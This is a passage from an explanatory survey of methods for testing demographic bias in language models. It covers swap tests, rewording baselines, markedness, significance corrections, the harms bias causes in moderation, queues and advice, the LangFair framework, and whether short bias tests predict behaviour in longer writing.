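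This gap was statistically significant for two of the models, but only because the sample was so large. The finding may not extend to freer writing, because the prompt restricted three of the four sentences in each summary to facts from the résumé.

The average gap can also be near zero because individual changes cancel out. Nghiem and colleagues found that word choice varied slightly more between names than between two runs with the same name. When another language model judged the candidates from their summaries, changing the name could change the decision, but no group consistently lost out. They call this "symmetric instability", which corresponds to model A.

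For hate speech, Wang and Song effectively use the other groups as a baseline. Changing "immigrants" to "Muslims" is about as big an edit as changing "women" to "Muslims", so a general sensitivity to changed words wouldn't explain why errors cluster on one group. For missed hate speech, at most four of their 28 combinations of model and group had a 95% interval that excluded zero. We would expect one or two by chance, but three of the four were for women.

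The errors were also repeatable. When Hy4 Preview missed a hateful statement, it tended to miss the misspelled version too, with a correlation of 0.55. Random errors would give a correlation near zero. But repeatable errors still don't separate the effect of gender from that of the phrase. "Women like you" is a more common way of complaining to one person than "trans people like you", so it may sound more personal.

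The common adjectives in Venkit and colleagues' disability test also served as a baseline edit. A matched rewording would be easy to add to most judging tasks, since sentiment and toxicity classifiers already return a score for each text. In a writing task, a tester could generate many replies to the original, swapped and reworded prompts, then check whether the Wasserstein distance from the original replies is larger for the swap than for the rewording.

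### Rewording both texts

A tester can also reword both texts of a pair in the same way and check whether the gap between their scores changes. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh did this with RoBERTa for sentiment and toxicity in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022).

For sentiment, researchers wrote 40 variants of seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the variants. Sentences about men received significantly more positive scores in six of the original templates, and the seventh showed no significant difference.

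Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from their original. Nine no longer showed a significant gap, three showed one where the original did not, and one, the only clear change of direction, favoured women where the original favoured men. Counting conclusions can exaggerate the instability, because a gap can go from just significant to just insignificant with hardly any change in size.

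In a toxicity test, researchers reworded five templates in 43 ways and compared each group's error rates with the overall rates. After the rewording, the summed differences in false-alarm rates fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, while those in the rates of missed toxic sentences rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording the templates could therefore change which model a developer would choose from these figures. About 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences came from a single template, so the totals mostly reflect how the model responded to variants of one sentence.

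Wording also affects models newer than RoBERTa. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. The answer depended on which question they used in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype. They also calculated how far a bias score from a limited number of queries would be from the score over a full set of 18 conditions. The average error was 10.6 points when all the queries used one template and 1.9 points when they were spread at random. Using many wordings therefore reduces the error without requiring more queries.

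Rewording a prompt can also change how often a model refuses to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a test in which two closed models rated 500 places on questions such as how intelligent the inhabitants are. The ratings did not appear less biased under the original wording than under four alternatives, which is evidence against developers having tuned the models to one published prompt. But when the prompt reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna refused to answer 61% of the questions about intelligence, up from 10%. A tester who dropped the refusals before comparing the two wordings would be comparing very different sets of answers.

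In writing tasks, the scorer can be sensitive to wording too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typing errors and altered punctuation changed some of the decisions made by language models judging other models' answers for bias. This sensitivity is a particular problem for dialect pairs, which often differ in spelling.

### Identifiers that make a sentence unusual

A baseline edit uses ordinary wording, so it doesn't show what happens when the identifier is unusual. People tend to mention a group only when it differs from what they assume to be the default, which linguists call markedness. American writers refer to a "Black president" but rarely to a "White president". *Marked Personas* (2023) traces the application of this idea to race and gender to the linguist Linda Waugh, who noted in 1982 that American texts usually leave white people's race unstated.

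A swap test breaks this habit by naming every group. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects sentiment results in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*. They inserted terms for six racial groups into three sets of templates and counted how often a model wrongly classified positive or neutral sentences as negative. They compared each group's rate with the average over all six groups. They also counted how often models wrongly classified negative or neutral sentences as positive.

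| Templates | Example | Errors on sentences about White people |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of White heritage." | Most models misread them as negative more often than average |
| NS-Prompts | "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." | RoBERTa and Llama 2 misread them as negative more often; other models were near the average |
| Regard | "The White person was a pimp." | Many models misread them as negative more often, but the gaps were somewhat smaller |

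The researchers first trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentiment. On all three sets, many models misclassified sentences about White people as positive less often than average. Several models showed a similar pattern for sentences about African Americans.

Training for sentiment might have caused this, so Kohankhaki and colleagues also tested the Amazon sentences on four models without that training. They used a plain question, a prompt with nine labelled examples, and, for three of the models, an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy was lower, between 43% and 72%, but the same pattern appeared for both White and African American text. They conclude that the pattern comes from the general text on which the models were first trained.

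Their explanation is markedness. Writers rarely state that someone is white, so a sentence that does is unlike most of the training data, and a model may make more errors on it. They point out that earlier researchers also noticed unusually low sentiment in GPT-3's texts about white people, and that other work shows language models learn to leave the default group unnamed.

All this evidence is indirect, and Kohankhaki and colleagues present markedness as a hypothesis. They didn't measure how unusual each sentence was for the model, or compare "a White cartoonist" with "a cartoonist". The hypothesis also doesn't explain why sentences about African Americans showed a similar pattern, since writers do often state that someone is Black. Attributing one result to prejudice and the other to markedness would require two causes for the same pattern.

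Some of the sentence pairs may also be asymmetric. A model could associate "A splendid show of White heritage" with white nationalist slogans, in which case a lower score would reflect the phrase's meaning and not its rarity. The sentences about cartoonists and other professions avoid this problem, and on those only RoBERTa and Llama 2 showed the excess of negative errors.

The effect may be smaller in newer models. Averaged over the three sets, the gap between the highest and lowest groups' rates of negative errors was 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 3 for Mistral 7B and 2 for Llama 3 8B. But Mistral's gap for positive errors was 14 points, close to the largest of any model tested, and all of these models are now old.

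A more direct test would compare each identifier both with no description and with an unusual but irrelevant description. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, did this in a game about trust. A model had to guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, based partly on another participant's report. The researchers varied only that participant's description, using irrelevant details such as "left-handed" as well as race and nationality.

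Irrelevant details made models more likely to treat the report as worthless, so a test that compared "a Black participant" with "a participant" would overstate the effect of race. But in some models, race had an additional effect. At its highest tested reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna dismissed the report in 46% of cases when the participant was Black and 9% when white. Claude Opus 5 never dismissed it, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra did so somewhat more often for white participants. The task is very different from sentiment analysis, but a sentiment test could use the same design, with "a left-handed cartoonist" as the baseline for "a White cartoonist".

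A model usually processes a common name as a single token and splits a rarer one into several, which can affect its response independently of race or gender. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) therefore treats the number of tokens in a name as a separate factor. Matching names by token count and frequency would reduce this problem but leave fewer names to choose from.

### Repeated tests and sample size

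A tester who makes many comparisons, as in the career-advice audit, should expect some to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction counters this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. In MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues grouped the tests into sets of twelve and required a *p*-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

The correction lowers the risk of false findings but makes it easier to miss real ones. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) address this by planning 36 comparisons in advance and using a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. They had five recent models assess job applications, loan requests and medical cases that differed only in the name, and found no significant difference in any of the comparisons after correction.

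They then added artificial differences to the data to see what size of effect their test could have missed. When they planted a gap of 0.50 in the rankings of medical cases, the analysis recovered 0.48. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero, so the test could miss a real gap of that size.

Second, they checked whether they could exclude a gap as large as one reported in earlier work. On a scale from 1 to 5, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than the same applications with White names. The data excluded an advantage above 0.084, and therefore the 0.090 found in the earlier work, which was on charitable aid. This is more informative than saying the result was not significant, because it limits how large the effect could be.

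One of their checks, on a smaller sample with reworded instructions, also produced a false alarm. Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but they had by chance been attached to weaker applications. Comparing only the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01. A swap test can go wrong in the same way if filters or refusals remove one text from a pair and the tester keeps the other.

Small samples can also make a strong directional effect hard to detect. In 100 pairs with 15 flips, a split of 11 to 4 could easily be due to chance, even though nearly three quarters of the flips go the same way. Passing the usual significance threshold would take a split of at least 12 to 3.

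Whether a test detects a group effect also depends on the measure. In simulations with known effects, Yang and colleagues found that the divergence for each text detected moderate effects well, while the flip rate and two related measures detected them barely more often than chance. With 1,724 biographies instead of 4,472, Qwen3 8B's excess flips were no longer significant, although the regression still showed a clear gender shift.

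Thousands of sentences generated from a few templates resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent sentences. Treating them as independent makes chance results look significant. Wang and Song avoid this by resampling whole templates when they calculate uncertainty.

### What a null result leaves open

The main objection to the rewording baseline is that no rewording keeps the meaning exactly the same. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense ache" becomes a "fairly intense ache", which could reasonably affect a doctor's judgement. In a toxicity test, replacing "idiot" with "fool" could make an insult slightly milder. If rewording changes the meaning in these ways, the baseline is too high and a group effect has to be larger to exceed it. Yang and colleagues accept this and conclude that their test is conservative,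 meaning it is more likely to miss a group effect than to show one that doesn't exist.

Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't solve this, because some words matter more than others. A gender swap changes pronouns, which should be irrelevant to most diagnoses, while a rewording of the same size might change the description of a symptom. It would help to have people check that each rewording deserves the same label as the original, and to compare the swap with several rewordings instead of one.

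For large edits, the test can also make noise look like a real effect. Yang and colleagues often couldn't find a rewording that changed as many tokens as the expressive or hesitant versions did, so they used smaller ones. This makes the one significant finding in MedPerturb, the effect of expressive language, somewhat less certain. Rewordings for the gender edits almost always matched the size of those edits.

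They also checked that the test could detect an obvious effect. When they swapped a patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after rewording. The test can therefore detect a large effect, but it may miss a subtle bias with only 100 patients. If the data don't distinguish the swap from the baseline, a smaller effect may still exist.

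A model may still treat the two versions differently after a null result. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model violates invariance in about 15% of the medical questions, even if it is no more sensitive to gender than to wording. If the cause is general instability, training the model to ignore gender would probably not help much. The developer would instead need to make its answers more stable under any harmless edit.

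## Which tasks turn a difference into a harm

A gap between two groups' scores can be wrong and larger than noise without affecting anyone, because its effect depends on the task. A tester has to find out whom the output affects, what happens to them as a result, and whether the gap is large enough to change that outcome.

### Types of harm

Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources, opportunities or penalties between groups. A bank causes it when a biased score leads it to turn down more Black applicants, as does a website when it deletes more comments about gay people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example, automated exam scoring that works differently for students whose backgrounds are missing from the training data.

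Gallegos and colleagues distinguish direct discrimination, where a system treats people differently because of their group, from indirect discrimination, where it relies on something linked to the group. Swap tests mainly detect the direct form, as the car insurance example showed.

Representational harm is demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. Slurs are the obvious case, but Gallegos and colleagues also include the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people, and software that understands one dialect worse than another. This harm can occur as soon as someone reads the text, without any decision or threshold. It can also lead to allocational harm, for example when a manager rejects an applicant after reading a stereotyped summary of their career.

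### Comment moderation

Suppose a website receives 10,000 harmless comments about each of two groups and removes every comment its toxicity model flags. If the model flags 4% of the comments about group A and 1% of those about group B, the site removes 400 harmless comments about group A and 100 about group B. The difference in flag rates results in 300 extra removals of comments about group A.

Suppose a second model has the same average score gap between the groups but scores all 20,000 comments below 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the site removes none of them. The gap could matter if the site lowered its threshold to 0.2 or began using the scores to decide which comments appear at the top of the page.

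The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is toxic, $C_{FP}$ the cost of removing a harmless comment (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a toxic one online (a false negative). Removing the comment has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is therefore cheaper when

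$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

If leaving abuse online is three times as bad as removing a harmless comment, the threshold for removal is 0.25. If the model overestimates *p* by 0.1 for comments about one group, the site removes those comments once their true probability of being toxic exceeds 0.15. By the same formula, that threshold would be right only if wrongly removing a comment about this group were about half as bad as wrongly removing any other.

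When a toxicity filter wrongly flags a sentence that mentions a group, it silences the writer, who often belongs to that group. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the streaming site Twitch and passes suspicious ones to a channel's moderators. They had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, some educational and some empowering, using 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one, although Twitch's guidelines allow certain sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering.

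Those sentences were unusually difficult. AutoMod's strictest setting blocked about 16% of harmless messages from four existing datasets. It also caught only 22% of the hateful messages, so much of the abuse in the test would have reached its targets. With only the relevant filter switched on, it caught 19.0% of misogynistic messages and 10.6% of those attacking disabled people. The messages about each group were different, so their wording may explain some of that gap.

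Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services and found that Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the statements were harmless, so the tool must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. On the dataset these statements came from, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Yet it scored a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would probably have caught much more of the hate speech, while also flagging more harmless statements.

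A swap test can miss such errors. Google's tool had an extremely high false positive rate for statements about Muslims, but swapping in a majority identity did not produce the large score gap that Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suspect the tool reacted to related words, such as "Islam", which the swap left out. A moderation audit therefore needs error rates on real comments as well as swapped pairs.

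Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found disabled creators censoring themselves or withdrawing from platforms after their content was wrongly removed. *Women's Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces* describes how a model could flag a person of colour's post about experiencing racism as hate speech, and how removing the post would further marginalise the writer.

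Abuse that goes undetected affects its targets and other readers. *Coping with online racism* reports that online racism, including racist messages aimed at other people, helps to explain psychological distress among ethnic minority adults, even after accounting for offline racism. This correlation can't show how much distress a single missed comment causes.

People also disagree about what a site should remove. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants rated identical comments, and the estimated probability of wanting a comment removed was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. Some groups that wanted more removals, including women, didn't find the comments more toxic. So people who agree on a comment's toxicity score could still want different thresholds for removal.

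If a site uses scores only to remove comments, a change in score matters only when it crosses the removal threshold. Wrongful removals are still harmful when they are spread evenly between groups, because each one silences somebody. Even a low error rate can affect many comments. Perspective API processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. If 1% of those texts had been harmless comments about a particular group, and bias had pushed one in a thousand of them over a site's threshold, 5,000 comments a day would have been wrongly flagged.

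### Customer feedback and other queues

A company might use a sentiment model to decide which customers to call back. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) gives an example of allocational harm in which a model systematically labels feedback in African American English as negative. Whether this is an allocational harm depends on how the company uses the label. If the company replies to negative messages first, these customers move up the queue and others wait longer. If it uses the label to identify hostile customers, the label puts speakers of African American English at a disadvantage.

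Scoring feedback may affect the person it describes as well as its writer. Suppose a manager awards bonuses based on employees' average sentiment scores. If a model scores "Lakisha was fine" lower than "Heather was fine", Lakisha could lose money. Even a gap of 0.03 could matter if the employees' averages are close.

Queues often have no fixed threshold, because the number of people helped depends on how many staff are available. The average gap between groups can then be badly misleading. Suppose four customers in group A have sentiment scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and four in group B have 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, as in the Wasserstein example. The averages are equal, but if staff have time to call only the two most dissatisfied customers, both calls go to group B.

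In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested how well common bias measures predict differences in selection rates between groups. They had ten language models score résumés for four jobs, and essays by native and non-native speakers of English. They then repeatedly drew pools of candidates, selected those with the highest scores, and compared the share selected from each group.

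| Measure | Correlation with selection gap: résumés | Correlation with selection gap: essays |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Wasserstein distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The average gap worked well for essays but was almost useless for résumés. Most résumé scores were high, with a long tail of low ones, so a few very low scores could change a group's average without changing which candidate ranked first. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the models' fairness by average gap, the ranking often placed more biased models ahead of less biased ones.

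The rank-biserial correlation compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It equals *f* − *u*, where *f* is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the first group's member ahead, and *u* is the share in which it ranks the second's ahead. This measure did much better, partly because it uses the same ranking as the selection. But it can still fail, as in the customer example, where each group has the lower score in eight of the 16 pairs, so the measure is zero even though group B gets both calls.

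The safest approach is to simulate the queue with a realistic number of messages and staff. The tester can then ignore any gap that doesn't change who gets help or how long they wait. The models in the experiment are now old and mostly small, but the problem comes from how people use scores, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

### Measuring public opinion

A researcher who runs a sentiment model on thousands of posts usually wants only the average. Errors in opposite directions are therefore less of a problem than in moderation, but small errors that all go in the same direction matter more.

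Suppose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 per post. Over 10,000 posts, the resulting error in the average is typically about

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.003.$$

If the model also scores every post about Muslim politicians 0.03 too low, the average will be 0.03 too low as well, an error ten times as large. Collecting more posts would make the result look more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

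A constant shift in sentiment scores matters less when a researcher tracks opinion about one politician over time, because it affects every month equally, but it matters a great deal when the researcher compares a Muslim politician with a Christian one. If a newspaper then reports that the public dislikes Muslim politicians more than it really does, the report could harm those politicians and perhaps other Muslims.

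Moderation can distort the average opinion in a survey of online comments by removing some comments beforehand. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research showing that toxicity detection on civic platforms, where residents discuss public issues, handles content about minorities inconsistently. If a platform deletes more harmless comments about a minority than about other groups, a later survey of the remaining comments will miss some of the opinions people expressed.

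### Summaries and descriptions of people

A summary should keep the tone of the original, so the most important difference between two summaries is usually in the facts they include. Suppose a model summarises identical complaints from two patients. It reports that the first patient had asked for help three times but leaves this out for the second. A doctor might respond to the first patient sooner, even though the two summaries could have the same sentiment score.

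Differences in wording between summaries can usually be ignored if the facts and emphasis are the same. But a tester should also check the decisions that people or software make from the summaries, because small differences can add up. In the résumé experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, average sentiment hardly differed between groups, yet changing a name could still change another model's hiring decision.

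In open-ended writing, two texts can differ greatly without harming anyone. A story about a Danish dentist and one about a Syrian dentist don't need the same plot or mood. A recurring pattern is more serious, such as the Syrian dentist being a refugee in nearly every story. Such a pattern mainly affects readers' beliefs and the Syrians who keep encountering the same description.

A single text can cause harm if it describes a real person. A false claim that a named dentist stole from patients could damage that dentist's career, even if it appears in only one of 1,000 outputs.

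A moderation filter can add a decision threshold to a writing task. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American television programmes, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a substantial share of them as violations. If such a filter reacts to demographic identifiers, a writer may find it harder to get a story about one group than about another.

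### Advice and recommendations

When a model gives advice, the differences that matter most are those that change what the user does. A user who asks for a lower salary because of the model's advice may earn less for years. A difference in politeness matters less if both users get the same information and the same encouragement to act on it. Sentiment scores can't reliably distinguish these cases, since "You should ask for $60,000" and "You should ask for $80,000" have the same tone.

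Unequal advice is also hard for users to notice because they normally see only their own reply. Some differences in advice are appropriate, however. Bouchard contrasts career guidance for students, which should not depend on gender or race, with clinical guidance, which may need to recommend different screening tests for men and women.

A recommender returns a list, such as jobs, products or news articles. Jaccard similarity compares two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on at least one, the same ratio that label distance uses. If a man and a woman each get ten jobs and eight are the same, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. This figure doesn't show whether the woman's other two jobs are better or worse than the man's. Jaccard similarity also ignores order, so two lists of the same jobs have a similarity of 1 even if the best-paid job is first on the man's list and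 last on the woman's. Bouchard therefore includes two other measures that account for order.

Whether a difference matters depends on what the model is recommending. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a finding that models can recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects, which could affect their income. Recommending different films has a much smaller effect on any one user, though it can still reflect a stereotype.

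Recommendations also affect the people whose work is ranked. Suppose a website ranks restaurants by the sentiment of their reviews, and the word "Mexican" lowers the score. Mexican restaurants then lose customers, no matter who is searching. Even a tiny difference in score can matter, because a restaurant that moves from the first page of results to the second may lose many of its visitors.

### LangFair's decision rules

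*Bring Your Own Prompts* is a revised version of the paper that introduced LangFair's framework for choosing fairness measures. Bouchard argues that testers should evaluate a use case (a model together with the prompts people will give it), because a model may be fair in one application and unfair in another. The choice of measures depends on the task and on the answers to a few questions.

| Task | Condition | What to measure |
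|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Always | Toxic and stereotyped replies |
| Writing text | Prompts mention a group, and replies should not depend on it | Similarity and sentiment of paired replies |
| Classifying texts linked to people's groups | Each group should receive the label equally often | Gap in the share that receives it |
| Classifying texts linked to people's groups | Error rates should be equal, and the label leads to assistance | Gap in false negatives |
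| Classifying texts linked to people's groups | Error rates should be equal, and the label leads to a penalty | Gap in false positives |
| Recommending items | Prompts mention a group, and lists should not depend on it | Overlap and order of paired lists |

When a model predicts disease to direct people to treatment, a sick person it misses may go untreated, so the tester compares false negatives. Bouchard treats rejecting a loan application as a penalty, so the tester compares false positives. This works if "positive" means rejection. If the developer uses "positive" to mean approval, wrongly rejected applicants are false negatives, and a tester who still compares false positives will measure the wrong error.

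In comment moderation, a flag both penalises the writer and protects the people the comment attacks, so the tester can't choose between assistance and penalty and needs both the false positive and false negative rates. It is also unclear whether the rules for classification cover a comment that mentions a group but whose author is unknown. The framework is more useful here as a list of questions than as a procedure for selecting one measure.

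The original version of the paper tested six use cases, pairing GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro with three sets of prompts each. GPT-3.5 Turbo often wrote toxic text in reply to the most provocative prompts, but only 0.3% of its conversation summaries were toxic. However, a stereotype classifier flagged 21.3% of those summaries, a higher share than on either of the other prompt sets. A company that chose a summarising model by its toxicity on provocative prompts would therefore have tested for toxicity when stereotyping was the likelier problem.

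The revised version covers 25 use cases, each pairing one of five newer models with one of five sets of prompts. Bouchard collected about 25,000 replies for each. The results for GPT-4o mini show how much the prompts matter. The last two columns compare replies to a prompt about men with replies to the same prompt about women, and a similarity of 1 means the replies have practically the same meaning.

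| Prompts | Toxic | Stereotyped | Sentiment gap | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative sentence openings | 29.3% | 10.2% | 0.017 | 0.70 |
| Harmless sentence openings | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.031 | 0.69 |
| Conversations to summarise | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| Stereotyped opinions to agree or disagree with | 1.3% | 23.0% | 0.137 | 0.65 |
| Openings such as "The woman should work as" | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.003 | 0.55 |

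The largest sentiment gap appeared when the model responded to stereotyped opinions. Replies about men were more positive, but this isn't necessarily a fault. A reply that firmly rejects an insult to women may contain more negative words than one that rejects a milder claim about men.

Bouchard interprets the low similarity in the last row as evidence that models respond to gender even when their text is harmless. That conclusion needs a baseline showing how similar repeated replies to the same prompt are. The sentiment gap of 0.003 is not evidence that either gender got more positive text.

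The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of prompts, at least for prompts that often provoke toxic text. In Bouchard's results, the share of toxic text on the provocative prompts ranged from 18.1% for GPT-4o to 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4o's own share ranged only from 0% to 18.1% across all five sets of prompts. Bouchard's conclusion that results vary more between sets of prompts than between models therefore does not always hold.

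The rules do not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Bouchard advises developers to set the limit with experts and the affected communities. A queue simulation or an estimate of extra removals would give them something concrete to discuss.

### An open chatbot

The framework assumes that the tester knows what people will ask. A public chatbot user may want a summary, a salary estimate and medical advice in one conversation, and each calls for different measures. The rules also cover only single replies, so they can miss unfairness that builds up over several turns.

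Checking whether prompts mention a group is also harder with a chatbot. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches prompts for listed words, with ready-made lists for gender and for race or ethnicity. Testers can add their own lists, but the search will still miss indirect cues such as dialect.

Testers can't decide once for a whole chatbot whether its replies should depend on the demographic group. If they decide that replies should not, correct advice about prostate cancer screening counts as a difference between men and women. If they decide that replies should, they skip the paired comparison and never check whether women get lower salary estimates.

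Bouchard acknowledges that unpredictable prompts are a problem and recommends monitoring replies while the chatbot is in use. A toxicity classifier can catch an insult this way, but no classifier can detect from one reply to a woman that a man would have received a higher salary estimate. The company has to generate a second reply to the same request with the gender swapped to find that out, as Bouchard also suggests.

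Doing this for every request would roughly double the cost, so a company could test a random sample. It could also decide whether the replies to each sampled request should match, using labels like those of Demir and colleagues, who mark a pair of requests as invariant, dependent or agnostic. The rules then work reasonably well because they apply to one request at a time. The company still has to settle disputed cases, and a small sample may miss rare but serious cases.

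### Whether a small difference in tone is a harm

Suppose a chatbot gives men and women equally good advice, but its replies to women are always slightly less warm. No decision changes, and nobody gets less information.

One argument for calling this a harm is that unequal treatment can be wrong in itself. A shop assistant who is consistently less friendly to Black customers treats them unfairly, even if they all get what they came for. A small difference in tone is also worse when it is consistent, because it recurs in every conversation instead of roughly evening out over time as random variation does.

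Widespread use of one model strengthens this argument. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a warning about an "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model shapes moderation standards around the world. Something similar could happen with tone: a woman who finds one shop assistant unfriendly can go to another shop, but she may meet the same chatbot at her bank, her university and her doctor's surgery.

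The main argument against treating such a difference as a harm is that software can detect differences too small for any reader to notice, such as the gap in hedging in the career-advice audit. Users also don't see each other's replies, so they have nothing to compare theirs with. And a less warm reply isn't always worse, since blunt criticism of a business plan may help more than praise.

The comparison with a shop assistant is also limited, because a slightly lower average sentiment score may not convey any attitude. Customers who notice the assistant's coldness reasonably take it as a sign of contempt, which is much of what makes it hurtful. Trying to remove the difference in scores can also make a model's texts less relevant to the prompt, as the sentiment training by Huang and colleagues did.

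People can be affected by a difference they don't notice. Slightly less encouraging replies might lead some women to apply for fewer jobs without knowing why. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people the same advice in one of the two tones, then measuring how many applications they send and how respected they feel.

If the tone made no difference to either, the only reason to call the gap in tone a harm would be the principle of equal treatment. A company may have good reason to follow that principle, but it should probably fix unequal salary advice and wrongful removals first. Even without such an experiment, a consistent gap in tone is a good reason to read the replies, because the cooler ones may also contain worse advice.

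## Whether test results predict behaviour in ordinary use

Most swap tests use short sentences or ask for a short answer, while people ask chatbots for stories, plans and advice that run to hundreds of words. A developer who chooses a model because it did well on a short test assumes that the result carries over to longer answers. Researchers who have checked this, mostly for gender and race, have often found that short tests poorly predict how models behave in longer answers.

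### Short tests and longer writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a short test of gender stereotypes with three longer writing tasks. The short test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and records how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). It covers 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female. In the longer tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and paragraphs for people learning English. A text counted as male if most of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female.

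The prompts name an occupation, and gender appears only in the output, so this test is related to the swap test but isn't one. It still checks whether bias in a one-word answer predicts bias in a longer one.

For each occupation *o*, let $m_o$ and $f_o$ be the shares of male and female results, $s_o$ the share that matches the majority gender in that occupation, and $a_o$ the share that doesn't. The three measures are

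$$\text{neutrality} = \operatorname*{mean}_o |m_o - f_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \operatorname*{mean}_o (m_o - f_o), \qquad \text{stereotype} = \operatorname*{mean}_o (s_o - a_o).$$

A model that always follows the majority gender scores 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. A model that writes only about men scores 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of seven models (three versions of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM) matched the ranking from each longer task. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

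| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the least biased model on the short test was different from the least biased model on the longer task, although choosing at random would also produce no matches about a quarter of the time. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

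Results on the longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Across nine models, now including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the average correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A longer test is therefore not enough if its task differs from what the model does in ordinary use.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Lum and colleagues treated the lowest skew as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased. The neutrality score also depends on the number of texts. A model that chose each character's gender by coin toss would score about 0.15 with the 30 texts per occupation collected from Llama 2, and about 0.10 with the 64 from Flan-PaLM. But the correlations stayed low when Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for the Llama models, and the short test's results varied more with wording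 than those of the longer tasks.

### Why measures of generated text disagree

Even tests that all score generated text can rank models differently. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compared BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST on ten models, all now old, such as GPT-2 and OPT. In HONEST, the tester counts hurtful words in the models' continuations of a set of prompts. The correlation between measures was 0.30 for gender and 0.18 for religion.

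Researchers give six reasons why fairness measures can disagree. Prompts differ in grammar, wording and source, which affects how closely they resemble a model's training data. Only some prompts invite hostility. The measures also count different things, such as toxicity or hurtful words, and cover different groups. For gender, BOLD covers American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also includes transgender and non-binary people. A model could write equally politely about actors and actresses and still be hostile to transgender people, in which case the two measures should disagree.

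Zayed and colleagues then had three language models paraphrase the prompts, tried many combinations of the paraphrases, and kept the combinations on which the measures agreed most. This raised the correlations to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion. But trying many combinations will produce some agreement by chance, especially with only ten models to rank. Measures that agree can also be inaccurate, since they can share an error.

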